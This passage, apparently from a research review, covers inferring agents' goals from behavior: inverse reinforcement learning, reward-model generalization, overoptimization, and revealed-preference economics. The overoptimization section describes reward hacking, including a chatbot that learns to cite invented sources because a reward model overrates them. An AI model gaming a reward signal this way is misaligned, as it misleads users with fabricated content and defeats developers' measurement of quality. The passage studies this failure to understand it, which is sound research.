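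This is a more serious problem for someone who wants to help an agent get what it wants than for someone who wants to predict it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, which is enough to predict everything the agent does. The split between planner and goal matters to a forecaster when the planner changes and the goal does not. Suppose an adviser teaches an investor to avoid common mistakes. A forecaster who blamed the investor's past losses on mistakes will expect the losses to shrink, while one who blamed them on a love of gambling will expect them to continue. The same question comes up when a developer gives an AI agent more time to search for good actions.

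People often agree about each other's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what humans want and how they think. An observer cannot derive these assumptions from behavior alone, even by favoring simpler explanations.

### Small errors about how an agent decides

In practice, researchers assume a decision rule that they know is only roughly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how far the error can distort the inferred reward. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

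An observer can be wrong about an animal's noise level and still predict its behavior correctly, as long as that level doesn't change. If the animal's noise level λ is 1 and the observer assumes it is 2, the observer will conclude that water is worth 2 to the animal instead of 1. The two errors cancel when the observer predicts behavior after the swap, so the prediction is still 27%.

Errors about the agent's patience do not cancel in this way. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor the observer assumes is even slightly wrong, the observer cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about the dynamics the agent responds to. Both results arise because reward can be moved between time steps or outcomes, which also made inferred goals unreliable in new environments. Errors about patience are a practical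 worry because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

Small errors in measuring behavior can also reverse the inferred goal. For example, an animal that very slightly likes water and one that very slightly dislikes it both press left about half the time. Skalse and Abate show that such reversals are possible under any decision rule in which behavior changes smoothly with reward, including softmax. These are again worst cases, and restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of them.

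Larger errors about how an agent makes decisions can mislead an observer even without such a contrived setup. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a short-sighted agent on a grid with one reward nearby and another farther away. The agent looks at most four steps ahead, so it goes to the near reward without considering the far one. An observer who assumes the agent is noisily rational will conclude that the far reward can't be worth much more, and could then mispredict the agent's choice when both rewards are close. In their simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference much more than differences between kinds of irrationality did.

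Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about small errors. They too construct cases where a tiny bias ruins the inference, but the bias has to target exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. They then prove that such failures cannot happen, on average over possible recordings, if behavior responds to reward in a sufficiently regular way. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must never switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Under this condition,

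expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between true and assumed behavior

where c is larger when different rewards produce more clearly different behavior. Improving the model of how the agent decides therefore tightens the guarantee on the inferred reward.

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward. In their experiments, the observer has to infer only one number, such as the value of reaching a goal square, so reward can't be shifted between time steps. Their upper limit on the divergence can also be very loose. For an agent with 5 actions, rewards of at most 1 and a true discount factor of 0.8, the limit is 50 if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. By comparison, an animal that went from pressing left 73% of the time to 27% would produce a divergence of only 0.46.

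The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to copy them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-optimal piloting misjudged where they were trying to land. This error shrank as the researchers gradually changed the assumed pilot from near-optimal toward the copy of the human players. They saw no sign that a small mistake about how the players flew caused a large mistake about where they were trying to land.

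A forecaster who infers the reward with only a small error still can't guarantee anything about behavior in a new environment. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments magnify small differences between the inferred and true rewards, so they offer no bound on performance in an unknown environment.

### Modeling limited planning

An observer can model where an agent's mistakes come from instead of treating them all as random noise. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that an agent searches for a plan until its search budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and then searches again. The budget varies randomly, and the search favors promising steps without always taking the best one. The observer starts with many guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After each new observation, the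 observer extends the plans where necessary and gives more weight to the guesses that fit.

An observer who allows for limited planning can infer a goal from a failure. In one maze, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors and has to collect two more keys to reach it. It uses its first key on a door too early and gets stuck. The method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because opening that door makes sense for an agent that wants the gem and has not planned far ahead.

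Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with a form of IRL that assumes noisy rationality. They also tested a version of IRL that received, in advance, the states the agents would visit. This made its computations much easier but would be impossible in practice. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of a run.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planning | Ordinary IRL | IRL with advance knowledge |
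|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Detecting a cyberattack | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the gem and cyberattack tasks, ordinary IRL did no better than chance because it could not finish computing over so many states. With advance knowledge, IRL beat the limited-planning method on all four tasks at this stage, though it was behind on three of them after only a quarter of each run. Much of the limited-planning method's success therefore came from needing less computation. But its estimates were also closer to those of eight people across ten runs, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.51 for IRL with advance knowledge.

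The method also still worked when its model of planning was somewhat wrong. On runs by five human players, it identified the goal 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task. When simulated agents gave up searching much sooner than modeled, accuracy in the gem task fell from 73% to 53%. When they planned better than modeled, accuracy rose to 90%.

To get these results, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that the observer knows every possible goal, of which there are never more than 20, and how every action changes the environment. The observer also assumes that the agent plans with a particular family of search methods. These assumptions rule out the strange explanations that trouble Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer never considers an agent that hates gems and plans badly on purpose. The tests also cover only inferring an agent's goal in the environment where the observer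 is watching it, not predicting what it would do in another.

### What the agent believes

Agents with opposite goals can act the same way if their beliefs also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her hand, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and think, given the cards, that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that his hand is stronger. An observer who picked the wrong explanation would mispredict what she does when she knows his cards.

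Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent whose goal is known but whose world model is not. They represent a world model as a set of causal rules that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. They assume that the agent is competent, or grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the original environment. Formally, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V stands for all the variables in the problem, P̂ for the agent's beliefs and P for the real probabilities. They also assume that the agent chooses optimally, meaning that it picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model.

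In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the original environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Treatment 1 makes all of these patients healthy, and treatment 0 makes half of them healthy. The AI has learned the effects of both treatments exactly, and its goal is to make as many patients as possible healthy. It will now treat people who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in that range.

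The AI knows how 40% of the new patients will respond, because their blood pressure would have been in the range anyway. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond with their blood pressure in the range, so the AI could believe anything about them. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the original data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 helps two-thirds of the unfamiliar patients and treatment 0 helps none, so the AI expects 80% of all patients to be healthy on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. In the other, treatment 0 helps all of the unfamiliar patients and treatment 1 helps none, so the AI expects 40% of all patients to be healthy on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has seen the results of both treatments still can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

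The preference gap is how much better the agent expects one decision to be than another. To find the lowest possible gap, the observer assumes the worst about one treatment and the best about the other:

- Treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4
- Treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

The observer can rule out neither treatment, because the lowest gap is negative both for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and for treatment 0 over treatment 1. If the lowest gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 were positive, the AI would prefer treatment 1 under every world model that fits the data, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

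Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two treatments. If there were ten, it would be useful to know that the AI would not choose a particular dangerous treatment, even if the observer could not tell which of the others it would choose.

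Their Theorem 1 covers any change that fixes some variables at known values z, as the second drug does. Let Y be the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out decision d′ exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] − (P_d′(z) E_d′[Y | z] + 1 − P_d′(z)) > 0

where E_d[Y | z] is the average utility seen in the original environment after decision d when the variables had the values z. The term before the minus sign is the least that the agent could expect from d, with zero utility in every unfamiliar case. The part in parentheses is the most it could expect from d′, with full utility in every unfamiliar case.

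If the agent also sees some context c, such as a patient's age, the condition becomes

P_d(c, z) E_d[Y | c, z] ÷ (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)) − (P_d′(c, z) E_d′[Y | c, z] + 1 − P_d′(z)) ÷ (P_d′(c, z) + 1 − P_d′(z)) > 0

The denominators allow for all the unfamiliar cases having context c. If no decision d meets the condition, then for each alternative to d′ there are two world models that fit the data, one in which the alternative is better than d′ and one in which it is worse.

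The condition also shows why an agent's choice is easier to predict in a setting that was common in the observed data. The agent's beliefs are unconstrained only in the unfamiliar share of cases, which is 1 − P(z). Suppose that 90% of the original patients had blood pressure in the range, with the same success rates. The AI would then expect at least 0.9 from treatment 1 and at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55 from treatment 0, so the observer could be sure that it would choose treatment 1. With these success rates, the observer can rule out treatment 0 once more than two-thirds of the original patients are in the range.

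This theorem limits predictive accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether attributing a goal predicts better than attributing none. In the original environment, 60% of patients are healthy on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0, so an AI that doesn't know a patient's blood pressure would choose treatment 1. A baseline that attributes no goal would predict that the AI will keep choosing treatment 1. That prediction is right under one of the two world models and wrong under the other, so the baseline can't guarantee accuracy either.

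### Relaxing the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also work through the medical example for an observer who knows less. A value of −1 means the data provide no information about the choice.

| What the observer knows | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the original data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs are off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
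| The AI pursues a related goal, which it counts as met for at least 90% of healthy patients | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of new patients are in the blood pressure range, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

The second row relaxes the assumption that the AI is competent, and Bellot and colleagues estimated the numbers in that row by random sampling. The third row relaxes the assumption that the observer knows the goal. If the observer has no idea how the AI's real goal relates to patients' health, both values fall to −1.

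Decisions are harder to rule out if the observer can't assume the agent is optimal. An agent that doesn't notice small differences may pick a decision it expects to be slightly worse, so the observer can rule out a decision only if another is better by more than λ, the largest difference the agent can overlook. In the version with 90% of patients in the range, treatment 1 is better by at least 0.35, so the observer could still rule out treatment 0 if λ were 0.2 but not if it were 0.4.

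Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer's bounds become tighter when the agent is grounded in several environments, for example because it has also treated patients in experiments that fixed some of the relevant variables. Knowing part of the causal structure, such as which hidden factors affect both blood pressure and recovery, can also help the observer.

The bounds treat all world models that fit the data equally, including one in which a treatment that helped every patient in the blood pressure range helps none of the patients who newly enter it. A doctor with good reason to think this unlikely, and to think the AI had learned the same, could predict the AI's choice with some confidence. That confidence would come from knowledge of medicine and of how the AI learned, because the record of the AI's behavior fits this model no better or worse than one in which the treatment helps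 the new patients.

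## Do reward models predict human judgments outside their training data?

AI developers infer goals on a large scale when they train chatbots. They can't ask people to judge every answer a chatbot might give, so they show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. They then train a neural network, called a reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. In doing so, they attribute a goal to the raters, because the training method assumes that raters tend to choose whichever answer scores higher. The developers infer this reward from choices between texts rather than from an agent's behavior in its environment, which is what inverse reinforcement learning uses.

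A developer can use a reward model's scores in place of human judgments only if the scores stay accurate on answers the raters never saw, such as those on a new subject or in a new language. The unseen answers may also come from a chatbot trained to get high scores, and that training pushes the chatbot toward answers the reward model overrates.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give it in this form, where r is the score and A and B are answers to the same prompt:

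P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is e² ÷ (e² + e) = 73%. This is the softmax rule from the lever examples, with two answers in place of two levers and λ = 1. If A scored 4 instead, the probability would be 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both would leave it the same.

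During training, each comparison adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred))). The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty. Researchers then usually report accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the preferred answer scores higher (guessing would give 50%).

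### New subjects, languages and kinds of answer

Early results looked encouraging. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to tell which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on a different kind of instruction, across 69 such changes. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python programming problems was right on 84% of questions about US history. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports similar success across languages. Human judges preferred chatbots trained with a reward model from another language to the same chatbots without this training. Sometimes that reward model worked better than one from the chatbot's own language.

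Clymer and colleagues also wrote test items to catch specific mistakes. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though doing so would earn $100. Their reward models often scored the disobedient response higher on items like this. The researchers then compared the 30-billion-parameter model with a rule that uses no judgments and picks whichever response the original language model assigns a higher probability. The reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of items and the correct answers on only 66%. On six of the 15 changes that they selected as a hard benchmark, even their best training method scored near or below chance.

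RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The best model Malik and colleagues list averaged 84%. It scored 98% at spotting answers that missed the point of the question, but only 66% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Most labels come from correctness checks, such as a program that looks for the forbidden letter. A high score therefore means that a reward model can recognize correct answers, and the score predicts human judgments only to the extent that people prefer correct answers.

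Accuracy is lower on comparisons that people judged. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of chatbot answers with a clear human winner. A proprietary model predicted the winner 88% of the time in math, 74% in coding and 74% on general prompts. A public model was right 71%, 57% and 60% of the time. The samples were small, with 120 to 376 pairs per category.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested four standard reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative writing in English and Chinese that expert annotators had compared. The pairs were similar in length and free of factual and grammatical errors, so the models could not use correctness as a clue. They averaged 52.7% accuracy in predicting the annotators' preferences. Two of the models have almost identical English results, which may be a copying error, but the average without those two results is still only 54.7%.

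### Accuracy and advantage across collections

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide enough data in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* to check whether a reward model also loses its advantage over a baseline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one of three collections of judgments about which answer is more helpful, then tested it on all three. They also report how often the preferred answer in each collection was the longer one, which is the accuracy of a baseline that always picks the longer answer.

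| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |
| No training, longer answer wins | 56% | 59% | 56% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 beats the length rule by 23 points on its own collection but by only 2 points on Anthropic Helpful, where it is also less accurate. The model trained on Anthropic Helpful is slightly less accurate on UltraFeedback than on its own collection, but its advantage over the length rule grows from about 14 points to about 15.

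Some of the lost accuracy could come from Anthropic Helpful's comparisons being harder, since even the model trained on them gets only 72.6% right. The HelpSteer3 model makes 1.4 times as many errors as that model (39.0% against 27.4%), a ratio that Andrews and colleagues call transfer deterioration. Across all of Le and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar collections, which also covered judgments of harmlessness and a second family of models, training on the wrong collection lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points.

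The length rule is also a shortcut, a feature that correlates with people's preferences in the training data without being what they want. In three harmlessness datasets, the preferred answer was the longer one only 43%, 38% and 34% of the time, perhaps because refusals are often short. A reward model that had learned from the helpfulness data to favor length would do worse than chance on these. Clymer and colleagues cite earlier work in which even reward models with 175 billion parameters often ranked wrong answers above right ones when the wrong answers were longer. The CoinRun agents that ran right instead of seeking the coin had learned a similar shortcut.

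A reward model that scores well on one benchmark may still fail in these ways. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for the comparisons on which ten reward models disagreed most, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rather than a person to judge them. The model at the top of the RewardBench 2 table came last, matching the judge's choices 25% of the time. A model that had scored eight points lower on RewardBench 2 came first, with 92%. When two models disagree, one of them is wrong, so the ten models average about 50% on these comparisons, and the figures are weak evidence of their everyday accuracy.

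### A wrong goal or a different standard

A reward model may fail on new comparisons because it never captured what its raters wanted, or because the people who judged the new comparisons want something else. In the second case, even a perfect model of the original raters would fail. A researcher could separate the two causes by asking the original raters to judge the new answers. If the reward model mispredicts their judgments, it has inferred the wrong objective. If it predicts their judgments but not the new group's, the two groups have different standards.

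Le and colleagues did not run this test, and they acknowledge that their results cannot separate the causes. The three helpfulness collections differ in their prompts, answer styles and judges. HelpSteer3 uses graded judgments from several annotators, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. *LitBench* (2025) has the same problem, because both the stories and the judges changed between training and testing. Its reward models were trained on Reddit users' votes on stories, and they disagreed with the new judges on about 40% of pairs of newly generated stories.

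Other studies mainly change either the text or the standards people use to judge it. Translating a question probably changes people's standards very little, so the results across languages suggest that a reward model can capture an objective well enough to apply it to unfamiliar text. Standards of politeness, however, vary between cultures. *CRISP* (2026) found that small reward models trained on culture-specific preferences chose culturally appropriate answers better than much larger general ones. Collecting more judgments from the general models' original raters would not have eliminated this difference.

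*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark in which the best answer changes with the request. Each item has four answers in different styles, and each answer has its own prompt that makes it the best choice. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. In both cases, the user arguably has the same objective, which is to get an answer that suits the request. A reward model that had inferred this objective should do well, but the best scores among 24 models were 70% when comparing two answers and 49% when picking the best of four. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked a fifth of the items, so this is only indirect evidence about human judgments.

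Raters within a single group also disagree with each other, and the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't show how. A one-point gap between the scores of A and B could mean that every rater picks A 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. These two cases produce the same data if each rater judges the pair only once. The difference matters when the scores are used to predict the judgments of a new group, which might consist mostly of people who prefer B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail systematically for a minority of raters. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests predictions of individual users' preferences, and the best model's accuracy was below 76% in every domain. Larger models were not reliably better, and one 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a 7-billion-parameter model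 from the same family.

### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that the reward model badly overrates the chosen answer grows with n.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for people, because asking people about every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's judgments and then optimized against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

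Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, this curve fitted their results:

gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then rises by 0.83 when the reward model picks the best of 10 answers, by 1.00 when it picks from 150, and by 0.83 again when it picks from 8,000. Past the peak, the answers with the highest proxy scores are worse on average than those just below them, but using the reward model is still better than picking at random until the gain falls to zero.

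Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that even when a reward model has a low average error on its training distribution, a policy optimized against it can have high regret, meaning it earns much less true reward than the best available policy. Testing a reward model on ordinary answers therefore gives little protection against high regret after optimization.

Suppose a chatbot cites an invented source in one of every 10,000 answers, and the reward model overrates those answers by 10 points but scores all others perfectly. Its average error is 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.001 points. If the extra 10 points are enough to make those answers score highest, a chatbot optimized hard enough will invent a source every time.

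In general, if the rarest answer has probability m in the training data, an average error of ε allows that answer's score to be wrong by as much as ε ÷ m. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret, but the required error shrinks as the rarest answer gets rarer. Almost any particular text that a chatbot could write is extremely rare, so developers can't get the error low enough in practice. Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for when developers penalize a chatbot for moving away from its original behavior.

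These are statements about what can happen, and they leave open how often it does. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the damage depends on the amount of training data. In their simplified model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. If data is what limits the gain, doubling the limit means quadrupling the logarithm, which takes the number of relevant comparisons, pM, from 1,000 to about 8 trillion.

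Aouad and colleagues checked the pattern with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model in place of human judges; theirs had 70 billion parameters. The best gold score grew with the number of comparisons about as predicted. In their main test, the logarithm of that number fitted the scores almost as well as the square root of the logarithm did, but a directly proportional increase fitted badly.

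### Accurate judges and useful judges

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test predicts its usefulness better under mild optimization than under strong optimization. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, the results correlated strongly (0.87) with RewardBench 2 scores. They also trained chatbots against 17 reward models with reinforcement learning, a stronger form of optimization. Apart from the weakest reward models, those that suited the chatbot all gave similar results, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 50 to 69. When the reward model and the chatbot came from different base models, training often went badly even if the reward model had a top score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among leading reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench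 correlated with worse chatbots after training.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar reversal in creative writing. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used the verdicts to train other models to write. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on fixed comparisons than judges that answered immediately, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

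These rankings rely on a larger judge trained on Reddit votes, and the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the best version of a writer trained by an immediate-answer judge began with the same line. Human readers would probably penalize this repetition more than the larger judge did. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare some of the outputs, the writers trained by immediate-answer judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show which writers were better.

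### Remedies and their limits

Developers can limit overoptimization by stopping early or by penalizing the chatbot for moving far from its original behavior. But they need a measure of quality other than the reward model's score to know when to stop. Larger reward models also help, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists earlier results in which they led to higher gold scores. Averaging several reward models, or using their most pessimistic score, reduces overoptimization without eliminating it, since models trained on the same data can share errors.

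The most direct remedy for thin coverage is to collect new human judgments on the optimized chatbot's current answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

Le and colleagues tried to improve transfer between collections without new judgments by penalizing changes to the network's internal representations during training. They tested the method on models that had learned from a weaker model's labels. When they trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the method raised accuracy from 54% to 61% for one family of models but lowered it from 59% to 57% for another. Models that reason before scoring also had mixed results in *Beyond Correctness*. One got 82% of the English writing comparisons right, while two others got 57% and 63%.

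The best recent result under optimization comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which used a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward. The researchers calibrated these probabilities on answers from four other models and then froze the calibration. Over 100 steps of training a small language model, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. The researchers could measure this gap because they had an answer key, which also gave every answer one fixed standard. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method would work for questions on which raters disagree.

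## Does consistent choice show that a person has one objective?

People who train reward models assume that raters' choices reflect an underlying set of scores, and inverse reinforcement learning relies on a similar assumption. Economists can test this assumption by checking whether a person's choices contradict each other. If they do, no single objective fits them all. Otherwise at least one objective fits, but many others, or a simple habit, may fit too.

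### From Samuelson to Afriat

Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each purchase costs $10, and each time the other bundle would have cost only $8. The shopper has therefore turned down each bundle in favor of the other. Nobody with fixed preferences who likes having more of both goods would do this.

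The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this kind of reasoning in 1938. If someone buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B, economists call A "directly revealed preferred" to B. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out that person buying B when they could have afforded A.

The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper can choose A over B, B over C and C over A without violating it. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that people who satisfy the weak axiom may act as if they had a different "local" utility function for each pair of choices, rather than one objective. Houthakker's strong axiom (1950) also rules out longer cycles. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, used a version that allows for indifference between bundles, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

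To state GARP, write p for a list of prices, x for the bundle bought at those prices, and p·x for its cost.

- Bundle xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, so the person could have afforded xₛ when buying xₜ.
- Bundle xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of such direct comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ.
- The data satisfy GARP if, whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

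The person never buys a bundle when a cheaper one is available that they ranked at least as high in earlier choices.

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states this condition as the absence of any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict one. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies the condition exactly when there is a utility function that is continuous, concave and increasing in every good, and that gives each purchase the highest utility the person could afford. The function has to be increasing because a constant one, which represents indifference to everything, would fit any data, just as a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy.

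Afriat's theorem also gives a way to construct the utility function. The data satisfy GARP exactly when a researcher can find a utility level U for each purchase, and a positive number λ for the value of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of purchases

Uₜ ≤ Uₛ + λₛ pₛ·(xₜ − xₛ)

For the shopper above, this gives U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

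### Measuring how inconsistent someone is

Most people who make many choices contradict themselves at least once, so researchers need a way to measure how severe the contradictions are. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes Afriat's efficiency index as the most common measure. A researcher multiplies every budget by a fraction e before working out what the person could have afforded. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. At e = 0.8, the shopper's budget shrinks from $10 to $8. The other bundle costs exactly $8, so it is no longer strictly cheaper than the budget, and the index is 0.8. An index of 0.8 means that some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as everything that costs at least 20% less.

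Other measures can give quite different impressions of the same data. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on how much money a trader could make by exploiting the contradiction. The trader would buy each bundle where it costs $8 and sell it to the shopper for $10, making $4 on $20 of spending, or 20%. Another is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with each other, which is only 50% here.

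*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when the data violate GARP, if one bundle costs exactly as much as the budget allowed. A tiny change to a choice would then remove the violation.

### Experiments on giving and risk

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether generosity could come from consistent preferences. They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide between themselves and an anonymous partner. A token was worth between 1 and 4 points, often more to one person than the other, so the number of points a student gave up for each point the partner received varied. Most students made eight such decisions, and 34 made eleven.

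Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP, and for 14 of those a tiny change would have removed the violation. Three had an efficiency index below 0.95, a common but arbitrary cutoff. Although most students chose consistently, they did not all want the same thing. Forty kept everything, 25 always gave both people equal payoffs, and 11 gave tokens to whoever would get more points from them.

*Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) reports a more demanding test, on choices involving risk. In it, 93 students and staff at Berkeley each divided tokens between two accounts 50 times, at varying prices. Only one of the accounts, picked at random, would pay out. The average efficiency index was 0.954, and 60 of the 93 people scored above 0.95. Choi and colleagues considered nine people, with scores below 0.80, too inconsistent for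 a utility function to describe.

Scores were lower among the general public. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) ran a 25-decision version online with 1,182 Dutch adults, whose average index was 0.881. High-income people scored 3.3 percentage points higher than low-income people, and young people scored 5.1 points higher than old people.

Choi and colleagues also found that more consistent people were richer. Among people with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, a one-standard-deviation increase in the consistency index was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth. Controlling for risk tolerance, conscientiousness and past income barely changed the result, though scores on a short reasoning test accounted for some of the association. They conclude that the index captures a general ability to make good decisions. But the main analysis covered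 only 517 households, and a correlation can't rule out every other explanation. Even if they are right, a forecaster who knows how well a person pursues an objective still needs to know what that objective is.

More recent evidence suggests that consistency depends on the setting. Chen and colleagues asked 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 decisions about risk each, then compared these choices with two years of the same people's meat and vegetable purchases. Consistency in the experiment was not correlated with consistency in the supermarket, whichever index they used. In a second experiment, 302 customers made decisions about risk, giving and food, and their consistency scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated.

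Purchases in the supermarket were more random, and their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. This noise could hide a general ability to choose consistently, but it would also make the purchases hard to predict. A high score in an experiment is therefore poor evidence that someone will choose consistently in a shop, let alone that the same preferences will guide their choices in both.

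### How easily random choices pass

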